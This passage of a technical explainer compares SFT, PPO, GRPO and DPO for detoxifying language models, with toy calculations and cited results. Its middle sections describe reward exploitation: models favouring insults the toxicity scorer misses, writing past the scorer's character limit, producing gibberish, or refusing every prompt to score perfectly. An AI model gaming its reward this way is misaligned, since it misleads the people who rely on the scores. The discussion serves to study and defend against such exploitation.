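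This reduction is much larger than the one SFT achieved, and it was measured with a scorer that was not used in PPO training. But PPO may have benefited from training on prompts from the same dataset as the test, while the SFT model was trained only on general web text. The two scorers may also share some errors, because Jigsaw built Perspective and published the comments used to train the reward model.

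The best-known recipe is Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a guide to the company's training library, TRL. It uses only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, so that the model writes enough toxic text to learn from. The reward is the raw "neutral" logit of the RoBERTa hate-speech classifier, which made training smoother than a probability did. For the test, each model continued 400 toxic comments from a different dataset. The last column is an estimate calculated from the standard deviations in the guide:

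| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Approximate standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.021 |

Toxicity halved in the middle model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, but the change in the largest model is smaller than its standard error and could be chance. The guide suggests fixing this with larger batches and fewer frozen layers, and reports that the larger models easily collapsed if the learning rate was too high. The evaluation used the toxicity measure in Hugging Face's own library, which by default uses the same RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward. This makes even the clear result for GPT-Neo-2.7B weaker evidence than the result of Faal and colleagues.

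Reported results also vary between implementations. For GPT-2 Large, *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports a toxicity probability of 4.4% after PPO, against 25.4% without it. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) reports 13.0% for PPO on the same base model. Differences in test prompts, or unannounced changes by Jigsaw to Perspective, could explain part of the gap. Differences in training could also contribute, because developers using PPO must choose the reward scale, β, the learning rate and many other settings.

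One of these choices is where in the completion to give the reward. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) compared a single reward for the whole completion, equal to 1 minus its Perspective score, with a reward after each sentence, equal to the score before the sentence minus the score after it. If the text scores 0.05 after one sentence and 0.60 after the next, the second sentence gets a reward of −0.55. Over a whole completion, the sentence rewards add up to the negative of the final score plus a constant, so both methods have the same goal. But sentence rewards penalize the specific sentence that raised the score, and the model trained with them reached lower toxicity in fewer steps and wrote more fluently. With its finer-grained signal, the token-level study also reported lower toxicity than PPO.

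The newest run with detailed figures is by Hu and colleagues. They used several classifiers to score the final model's continuations of 500 toxic prompts. After standard PPO, mean toxicity was 0.20% according to the classifier that had supplied the reward and 0.85% according to toxic-bert, an English classifier not used in training. A third classifier gave 6.98%, but it was designed for Danish, so its scores for English insults deserve little weight. The first two figures are both low, but toxic-bert's is about four times that of the classifier used for the reward. When the researchers discarded completions whose updates would have worked against a higher expected reward, toxicity fell much further on all the classifiers.

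### What happens when the scorer is wrong

PPO makes the completions that the scorer rewards more likely, including those it rewards by mistake. Suppose that the insult C (probability 0.20) is two completions: a slur (0.15) that the scorer catches and a sarcastic put-down (0.05) that it rates +1. With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimum gives the slur a probability of 0.3% and the put-down 5.9%. The toxicity rate measured by the scorer is then 0.3%, but the true rate is 6.2%. The put-down becomes slightly more common than before because it gains a share of the probability that the slur lost.

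Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a completion, so a model trained against it could also write anything after that point without penalty. A toxicity score doesn't measure whether a reply is useful either, so a model could get a perfect score by answering every prompt with "I'd rather not discuss that."

Degenerate text is the most visible failure. When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their model began filling its completions with fragments such as "cour cour cour". These aren't abusive, so the scorer would not penalize them. Blandness is harder to notice. In the GPT-2 Large results from *Learning Tractable Distributions*, PPO reduced perplexity from 25.6 to 14.3, but the variety of two-word sequences also fell, from 0.87 to 0.80, so at least part of the apparent gain in fluency probably came from more predictable text.

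The scale of the reward affects how strongly PPO can favor high-scoring gibberish. If rewards lie between −1 and +1 and β is 0.5, the optimal policy can make no completion more than exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the reference model did, so gibberish that starts with a probability of one in a million stays extremely rare. Raw logits are unbounded. With the same β, if the scorer gives the gibberish a logit 7 points higher than ordinary polite text, its probability relative to that text grows by a factor of exp(14), or about 1.2 million, and the model may write little else. Hugging Face's choice of raw logits made training smoother, but it also made training rely more on the KL penalty.

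### Defences against a faulty scorer

The KL penalty is the standard defence, and it works well against gibberish because the reference model rarely writes any. Developers often adjust β during training. Faal and colleagues set a target of 18 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for completions of up to 20 tokens. To stay near it, they changed β by at most 1% at a time.

The penalty does much less against insults that the reference model already writes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward exploitation on tasks with automatic checking, calls KL "not a free defense" because it ties the model to the mixture of good and bad answers that the checker already accepted from the base model. In the toy example, the put-down likewise makes up 5.9% of the completions that the scorer approves both before and after training. A strong penalty also holds back legitimate learning.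 In one of the study's settings, raising β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that the penalty reduces exploitation significantly but restricts what the policy can learn.

Better scoring deals with the cause, and the same study reports earlier findings that using several reward models together can reduce exploitation. A cautious version for toxicity would score each completion with several classifiers and use the worst score. If two classifiers each missed 5% of insults and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.25%. But toxicity classifiers often learn from the same Jigsaw comments, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. It therefore makes sense to choose classifiers with different training data.

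Developers can also train the scorer on text designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) did this with general-purpose reward models, then used them to train two Llama chat models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Chat models trained with these scorers stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with an ordinary scorer, and the scorer most strongly trained to resist such text still produced better chat models. The scorers rewarded overall quality, so a benefit for toxicity is plausible but unproven.

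Whatever the defence, the final evaluation should use a scorer that had no role in training, and preferably some human readers too. This can reveal exploitation, though it does not prevent it. If Hu and colleagues had used only the training scorer, they would have reported 0.20% and missed the higher figure from toxic-bert.

### PPO and GRPO in 2026

Many developers who train on tasks with checkable answers now use a simpler relative of PPO. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, dispenses with the value model. The policy writes a group of G completions for the same prompt, and each one's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

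Â_i = ( R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G) ) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

The mean and standard deviation (std) are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose seven of eight completions are benign and score +1, and the eighth is an insult and scores −1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so each benign completion has an advantage of +0.38 and the insult has −2.65. Every token in a completion receives the same advantage. GRPO therefore can't single out the word "idiot" within one completion, although comparing many completions has a similar effect over time.

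GRPO is otherwise largely the same as PPO. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which used GRPO to train a model to rewrite toxic sentences, describes the same clipped objective and a KL penalty towards a reference model. Its reward requires a rewrite to be less toxic and keep the meaning of the original, which is one way to avoid rewarding polite but useless text. A chat developer could similarly combine a toxicity score with a measure of helpfulness.

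PPO is still in use. Hu and colleagues used it for detoxification and GRPO for mathematics in the same paper. The choice of algorithm may matter less than it appears to. Zhao and colleagues found that PPO performed about as well as RLOO, another method without a value model, which uses the average reward of the other completions sampled for the same prompt as each completion's baseline. Faal and colleagues had already done without a value model in 2022. Dropping it saves memory, and the main argument for this kind of training still applies, because the model still learns from scores on its own completions and needs no preference pairs. The formula for the optimum also applies to any method that maximises the same reward with the same KL penalty, but not to a GRPO run with β set to zero, which removes the penalty.

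The weaknesses also carry over to GRPO. *Wrong the Same Way* observed models exploiting the reward under GRPO, and a group comparison is no better than the scores that go into it. The rarity of insults may be an even greater problem. If all eight completions in a group are benign and score +1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. At a toxicity rate of 3%, that happens in 78% of groups. Graded scores avoid the zeros, but dividing by a small standard deviation turns a trivial difference, such as 0.01 against 0.03 on a toxicity scale, into a strong training signal. Much of the training may then go toward learning which of several harmless replies the classifier scores slightly better.

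## The case for DPO on toxic and benign pairs

SFT trains only on good examples, and PPO needs a scorer and fresh completions throughout training. Once preference pairs have been assembled, DPO needs neither a scorer nor fresh completions. For detoxification, each pair holds a benign and a toxic completion of the same prompt, so the model learns both what to write and what to avoid. Training is otherwise about as simple as SFT because it uses a fixed dataset and an ordinary loss.

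*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and included code for the loss that runs to about ten lines. In its experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions. None of those tasks involved toxicity, so the case for DPO for detoxification depends on its mathematics and on later experiments.

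### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the optimum that PPO aims for, rearranged to give the reward:

R(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

This expresses the reward in terms of the policy, but nobody can compute the normalising constant Z for a real model because it is a sum over every possible completion.

Pairs remove the need to. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, assumes that the probability of preferring one completion depends only on the difference in reward. Write y_w for the preferred completion and y_l for the rejected one:

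P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(R_w) / ( exp(R_w) + exp(R_l) ) = σ(R_w − R_l), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the apology A has a reward of +1 and the insult C has −1, raters should prefer A with probability σ(2), or 88%. Now substitute the expression for the reward. Both completions answer the same prompt, so β ln Z appears in both rewards and cancels:

R_w − R_l = β ln( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β ln( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

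This holds in the toy model. At the optimum for β = 1, A rose from 0.50 to 0.605 and C fell from 0.20 to 0.033. The logarithms of the new-to-old ratios are 0.19 and −1.80, which differ by about 2, the gap between +1 and −1.

The last step replaces the unknown optimum π* with the policy under training and looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. Call the resulting difference the margin, m:

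m = β ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

L_DPO = −ln σ(m), averaged over all pairs

Each term of the margin acts as an implicit reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping Z loses no generality, because two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

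The equivalence with PPO's objective depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which detoxification data can easily violate. If the insult loses every comparison, the probability of preferring the benign completion is 100%, and σ(m) reaches 100% only when m is infinite. The loss can then always fall further, so β no longer determines where training ends. In practice, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data determine how far the model moves.

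### The gradient and one toy step

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(−m) × ( ∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x) )

The first term in the last bracket is the SFT gradient on the benign completion. The second is the SFT gradient on the toxic completion with its sign reversed, which supplies the penalty that Hong and colleagues found missing from SFT. The weight σ(−m) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. It starts at 0.5 because the policy and the reference model are identical. It is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

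In the toy model, take A as the preferred completion and C as the rejected one, with β = 1 and a single step of size 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change in logit | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Before × exp(change) | 0.824 | 0.300 | 0.121 |
| Probability after | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The logit of B, the curt but harmless correction, doesn't change, because its contribution is the same in both gradients and cancels. B becomes less likely only because the three probabilities must add up to one.

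The step sizes are arbitrary, so the methods can't be ranked by the insult's probability after one step (14% for SFT on A, 13% for PPO and 10% for DPO). With β = 0.1, a common setting, the DPO step would be a tenth as large, and doubling the rewards would double the PPO step.

A fairer comparison fixes the toxicity rate and measures how much else has changed. When repeated DPO steps on this pair reduce C to 5%, A has a probability of 0.76 and B has 0.19, with a KL divergence of 0.17. SFT on A reached the same toxicity rate with a divergence of about 0.37. If B replaces A as the preferred completion in half the pairs, A and B keep their original ratio and the divergence is only 0.094, the smallest possible at that toxicity rate. DPO can therefore match PPO's ideal result here, but only if the preferred completions cover the range of acceptable replies.

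### How researchers make the pairs

One way to make pairs is to steer a model towards writing abuse. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the benign continuation of each sentence by always choosing its most probable token. For the toxic one, the researchers attached a simple toxicity classifier to the model and, during generation, shifted the model's internal activations in the direction that the classifier associated with toxicity. Yang and colleagues later used the same pairs to train four base models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama-3.1-8B. The method can produce as many pairs as a team wants, but the abuse is artificial and follows encyclopedia text, which is very different from an argument with an angry user.

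Rewriting starts from toxic text that a model produced without steering. In the self-reflective framework of *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, a chat model does all the work itself:

1. The model responds to prompts from ToxiGen and then flags the toxic expressions in its own output. The most frequent words form a "signal list". For Llama-3.1-8B, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".
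2. During a second round of generation, software checks each new word against the list. When a word matches, the model judges whether the text so far is toxic.
3. If it is, the model rewrites the text. The software stores the original and the rewrite as a pair, and generation continues from the rewrite.

The model receives sample rewrites to imitate. One turns "That idea is dumb and won't work" into "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective". This removes the insult but also the judgement that the idea won't work. Training on many such pairs could teach a model to soften its disagreement as well as its language. The framework also depends on a model that can recognise toxicity. In the researchers' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly flagged about 1% of benign sentences, while the older Llama-2-7B chat model flagged 46%.

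A developer who already has toxic conversations can use each toxic reply as the rejected completion and add a benign reply to the same context as the chosen one. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) did this with training data that contained planted abuse. A toxicity classifier flagged the toxic replies, and a Llama-2 chat model wrote an empathetic substitute for each. Another version used the same canned substitute for every flagged reply.

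The remaining option is to sample several completions of each prompt, score them and pair the best with the worst. Rafailov and colleagues built their sentiment data similarly, sampling four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and using all six possible pairs from each set. The method is easy to apply to toxicity, but modern chat models rarely produce insults. At a toxicity rate of 3%, only about 11% of prompts would produce even one toxic completion among four. If the developer still pairs the best and worst completions of every prompt, most pairs will consist of two harmless replies with scores such as 0.02 and 0.05. Such pairs contain almost no information about abuse, and experiments on refusals have shown that they can also do damage.

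### Evidence from toxicity experiments

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained base models on the 24,576 steered pairs, all of them in English, and then tested the models in 17 languages. The test prompts were professional translations of RealToxicityPrompts and prompts written for particular cultures. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and Perspective scored them. The table gives averages over the 17 languages:

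| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

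For mGPT, expected maximum toxicity also fell, from 0.50 to 0.16. These reductions are large for difficult prompts and much more consistent than the SFT results of Beniwal and colleagues, in which toxicity rose or fell depending on the training language. However, Beniwal and colleagues used 300 sentences, compared with Li and colleagues' 24,576 pairs, and one of their models had already been trained for chat. Li and colleagues did not train a model on only the benign half of their pairs, so it is unclear from their experiment how much the toxic half contributed.

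The smaller reductions in the four largest models probably reflect the training set-up more than model size. Li and colleagues updated every parameter in the two small models, but in the others they trained only adapters, which contain under 2% of the parameters. After the same number of steps, the smaller BLOOM model was still more toxic when they trained it with adapters than when they updated every parameter.

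The benefit also varied by language. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. It tended to fall more in languages where the model's internal representations more accurately matched sentences to their English translations (correlation 0.73). Training on English pairs may therefore leave speakers of less well-represented languages with more toxic completions. Li and colleagues attribute the transfer from English to other languages to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages.

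When Li and colleagues trained mGPT at five learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, each increase reduced toxicity but raised the perplexity of the continuations. They suggest that the prompts are partly responsible. Around 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, so an abusive continuation is the natural one, and the scoring model assigns a low probability to a polite change of subject even if it is well written. Perplexity may therefore overstate the loss of quality, though by how much can't be determined from perplexity alone.

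The self-reflective framework provides evidence on chat models. Its researchers compared each model's own pairs with two existing datasets, one of rewrites by crowd workers (ParaDetox) and one of text generated by ChatGPT (DetoxLLM). All models trained with DPO, and the table shows the share of toxic completions on ToxiGen prompts:

| Chat model | Before | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Model's own pairs |
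|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

DPO reduced toxicity in every case, which is good evidence for the method. It is less certain that the models' own pairs work better than ParaDetox pairs, because both the models' own pairs and the test used ToxiGen prompts, and the training settings differed. With its own pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had a learning rate ten times as high as with ParaDetox, and it trained for two passes over the data instead of one. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on its own ToxiGen pairs reduced toxicity on ParaDetox prompts only from 9.2% to 7.3%. Perplexity also more than doubled for two of the four models, from 1.9 to 4.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.1 to 4.8 for Qwen.

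Cheruvu and colleagues tested DPO as a second stage after SFT. Their Llama-2 chatbot gave toxic replies to 51% of toxic contexts after training on the contaminated conversations. Training instead on data in which empathetic substitutes replaced the replies flagged by Perspective gave a rate of 14.9%. DPO on the corresponding pairs then lowered it to 6.2%, below the 8.8% of a chatbot whose training data had contained no planted abuse. With OpenAI's moderation service as the classifier, the rate was 27.5% after SFT and 15.4% after DPO. DPO helped most where the classifier had missed a lot of abuse, which suggests that the model generalised from the pairs it did have.

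The SFT stage was still necessary with DPO. On a separate, smaller dataset of subtler cases, in which replies agreed with toxic remarks, stereotyped people or overlooked a user's distress, the rate was 31% when the substitutes were left out of SFT and 3% with the full procedure. Cheruvu and colleagues also found that a lower β or more passes over the data reduced toxicity but raised perplexity, much as Li and colleagues found with the learning rate.

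### When the preferred completion also loses probability

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two completions, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Suppose training moves A from 0.50 to 0.40 and C from 0.20 to 0.02. With β = 1, the margin is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or 2.08, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.12, even though A, the friendly apology, is now less likely. The probability lost by A and C moves to other completions. This does little harm if B receives it, but a real model has countless other completions, including insults that appear in no pair.

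*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The loss makes it easy because, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected completion. Halving C from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the margin by 0.69, as much as doubling A from 0.40 to 0.80. The reference model offers limited protection, because the loss compares it with the policy only on the two completions in each pair.

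Razin and colleagues showed in an experiment with one-word answers that DPO can make the preferred answer much less likely. They trained three models to agree or disagree with a statement, then applied DPO to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. A language model computes each word's logit by multiplying an internal state by a vector for that word. Suppose the vectors have just one dimension, the strength of negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 1.5 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is preferred and "Never" rejected, a DPO step moves the internal state by the difference between their vectors, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The logit of "No" then changes by −0.5, that of "Never" by −0.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The step raises "No" relative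 to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

The same calculation is more reassuring for a clear toxic-benign pair. If the dimension is hostility, the step from an insult to a curt reply points away from hostility, so the displaced probability should tend to go to friendlier replies. This need not happen with two benign replies, because the difference between them could point in any direction.

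For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

CHES = ⟨h_w, h_l⟩ − ‖h_w‖²

Here h_w and h_l are the sums of those vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected completions, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means the model represents the two completions more similarly. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the probability of the preferred completions, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect, so checking whether a toxic sentence and its rewrite share many words is not enough.

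One worrying result came from using DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers sampled two replies to each request and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so a general reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B. The experiment measured compliance with unsafe requests, not abusive language. But a team that samples a mostly polite model and ranks its replies by toxicity score would also produce many pairs in which both replies are benign.

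### Remedies for displacement

The most direct remedy is to use better pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Pairs taken from a varied set of models and labelled by people also avoided the problem. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant reply usually had lower similarity scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant replies. For detoxification, it would therefore be reasonable to discard any pair in which both completions are benign or both are toxic. The steered pairs that Li and colleagues used are at least designed to meet this criterion.

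Developers can also change the loss. The simplest addition is an SFT term that penalises the model if the preferred completion becomes less likely. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this stopped refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering did. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes DPO-Positive, which also tries to keep the preferred completion from becoming less likely. The paper's own method adjusts the push against the rejected completion according to the pair's current probabilities, weakening it where further suppression would do more harm than good.

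Other proposals assume different causes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised, and adds a term that tries to keep the total probability of the two completions constant. Any probability that the toxic completion loses should then go to the benign one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the objective, on the theory that updates against rejected completions grow too quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply.

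A developer may not need any of these more elaborate methods for detoxification. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement is especially harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. A rude customer message has many acceptable replies, so it matters little if one polite reply replaces another. The large reductions in toxicity that Li and colleagues measured also suggest that any displacement in their models was mostly harmless. It would still be sensible to track the probability of the preferred completions during training and, if it falls, to read what the model now writes instead.

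## Does training have to include toxic text?

Advocates of SFT argue that training on benign completions is enough, because raising their probability must lower the total probability of all other completions. Advocates of DPO reply that in practice the probability of toxic completions may barely fall, so developers have to train the model against them explicitly. PPO also penalises toxic completions, but the model generates them itself during training, so nobody has to collect them.

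Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sort training methods by whether they have a "negative gradient", a term that lowers the probability of particular completions. PPO and DPO have one, but SFT on preferred answers and reward-weighted regression do not. Their experiments concerned general preferences, not toxicity. In one set, where the reward depended only on completion length, DPO clearly beat SFT when the starting model rarely wrote completions of the rewarded length, but the two did about equally well when it already favoured that length. On a large set of real preferences, DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model much more than SFT did. SFT on the preferred answers also made the rejected ones more likely, as Hong and colleagues had found in a far smaller model.

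If this carries over to toxicity, training on benign examples should work reasonably well on ordinary prompts, where a civil reply is already likely, and less well on abusive prompts, where the natural continuation is more abuse. Wang and colleagues' SFT results fit the prediction, since toxicity fell much less on toxic prompts than across all prompts.

### The same benign completions with and without toxic ones

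Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether training has to include toxic text, using four chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For SFT they used about 95,000 English news-site comments from a Jigsaw dataset, keeping only those that fewer than 10% of annotators had called toxic. For DPO they used about 25,000 English preference pairs, the same steered Wikipedia pairs that Li and colleagues used. As a control, they ran SFT on the prompts and preferred completions from those pairs, leaving out the toxic completions.

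Each model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for translated RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored them. The table gives expected maximum toxicity, averaged over the 16 test languages other than English:

| Chat model | Before | SFT on Jigsaw comments | SFT on preferred halves | DPO on full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
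| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

DPO reduced toxicity in all four models, by 37% to 41% in three of them and by about 11% in Gemma. Both kinds of SFT made every model slightly more toxic. The English results were similar. The Jigsaw result is weak evidence on its own, because Wang and colleagues had already found that training on non-toxic comments can raise a model's toxicity. The control is stronger evidence, because it used the same benign completions as DPO and still didn't reduce toxicity.

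However, the control differed in learning rate as well as in the presence of toxic text. The rate was thirty times higher for SFT (0.0003) than for DPO (0.00001). The higher rate could easily have damaged the restraint these models had acquired in chat training. When Neplenbroek and colleagues saved ten checkpoints of Llama 3.1 during training, most of the changes under SFT came in the first 20% to 30% of the run, while DPO changed the model gradually. Damage to chat training can't be the whole explanation, though, because SFT on the preferred halves also did not effectively detoxify the base versions of these models, which have no chat training to lose.

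Another explanation is that GPT-2 wrote the preferred halves as continuations of encyclopedia sentences, so SFT trained much stronger chat models to continue text as GPT-2 would. DPO trains on the difference between two such continuations. Whatever they share, including GPT-2's style, largely cancels in the gradient, leaving mostly the contrast between toxic and benign text.

The completions support the same conclusion. One of the researchers and an outside annotator read each model's completions for the prompts that had originally produced its most and least toxic text. In their least toxic completions, the original chat models often treated an abusive prompt as a quotation in a news story. After DPO, the models still did this, and one turned a string of insults into a report about a Canadian family. After SFT on the preferred half of each pair, the models produced the most openly abusive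 text, including slurs. The models trained on Jigsaw comments tended to repeat toxic parts of the prompt or to continue it in a hostile way without slurs.

In the same study, SFT worked better than DPO at reducing stereotyping, although DPO used a much smaller set of pairs. The SFT data were sentences that people had rewritten to change the gender, race or age of the person described, for example by turning "women like shopping" into "men like shopping". These sentences contradict a stereotype, whereas a harmless comment about house prices doesn't contradict an insult. Benign examples may therefore work when they contradict the kind of text that training is meant to reduce.

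### What English training did to other languages

All the training data were in English, and some of the reduction in toxicity came with a loss of ability in other languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave each model 1,000 neutral sentences per language and checked whether the continuation was entirely in the same language. In languages other than English, Llama 3.1's continuations passed this check 81% of the time before training and less often after DPO. In one example, the continuation was toxic and in German before training, and harmless but in English afterward. The two Aya models still continued in the prompt's language after DPO, but their text became less fluent.

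Switching to English could also distort the toxicity scores. The main results count only completions in the prompt's language, so a switch leaves fewer to score, and the highest of 15 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25. But when the researchers counted every completion, Llama 3.1's score still fell from 0.551 to 0.367, nearly the same drop as in the main results, so excluding completions explains little of the improvement.

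SFT made the models more toxic here. It also made them less consistent in language, less varied in vocabulary and less accurate on multilingual exam questions, although the text that stayed in the right language became more fluent.

These findings are less reassuring than those of Li and colleagues, who reported little loss of multilingual ability after DPO and slight gains in some languages. Li and colleagues tested mostly base models, while Neplenbroek and colleagues tested chat models and asked whether users would still get an answer in their own language. The two teams also disagree on what predicts success. Li and colleagues pointed to how closely a model's internal representation of a sentence matches that of its English translation, but Neplenbroek and colleagues could confirm this only for the Gemma models. They found that the amount of web text in a language was a more consistent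 predictor, with a correlation of 0.40 for the Llama 3.1 chat model, though it had no predictive value for the Aya models. They recommend detoxifying a model in the languages its users speak, especially those with little web text.

### Benign paraphrases alone and toxic paraphrases alone

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, went further and trained on each kind of text separately, testing their own method on Mistral-7B, an open base model. For each harmless sentence in a dataset, they asked Vicuna-13B, a chat model without the usual safety training, for several plain paraphrases and several very toxic ones. The toxic versions kept the meaning and much of the wording, so Mistral-7B had to learn the difference in tone.

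Their loss compares perplexities. Let c be the average perplexity of the benign paraphrases. Each paraphrase x gets a closeness score, and training tries to raise the ratio J:

s(x) = exp( −|perplexity(x) − c| )

J = Σ_benign s(x) / ( Σ_benign s(x) + α × Σ_toxic s(x) )

The weight α is 1 or slightly more. Suppose two benign paraphrases have perplexities of 9 and 11, so that c is 10, and a toxic one has 10.5. With α = 1, J is 0.55. If training raises the toxic sentence's perplexity to 15, J becomes 0.99. The model does best when the benign versions have similar perplexities and the toxic versions have much higher ones.

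To see which part mattered, Klein and Nabi trained one copy of the model only to make the benign paraphrases more likely, which amounts to SFT, and another only to make the toxic ones less likely. They also trained models with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The test prompts were toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and each model continued each one for up to 128 tokens. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, measured toxicity. A second program measured how similar in meaning each continuation was to its prompt, with 1 meaning identical.

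| Training | Toxicity | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% ± 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Benign paraphrases only | 65.1% ± 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Against toxic paraphrases only | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| PPO | 13.9% ± 3.7 | 0.35 |
| DPO | 7.4% ± 3.0 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 28.3% ± 2.9 | 0.46 |
| Klein and Nabi's method | 4.3% ± 1.0 | 0.40 |

Training on benign text alone nearly doubled toxicity, to 65%. The trained model's similarity score of 0.77 suggests that it had learned to repeat its input, which was toxic. Results for untrained models support this explanation. Falcon-7B had a similarity of 0.66 and a toxicity of 59%, and Llama-2-7B had 0.84 and 77%. A straight line between those two points gives about 70% toxicity at a similarity of 0.77, so copying alone could account for the whole rise, and the benign paraphrases probably didn't teach the model any new hostility.

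Training against toxic text alone reached 0%, but only because the model stopped writing language. Its output consisted of single characters. The toy model shows how this can begin. If training does nothing but lower the probability of C, the insult, then three steps of size 1 give:

| | A (apology) | B (curt correction) | C (insult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After step 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
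| After step 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| After step 3 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.003 |

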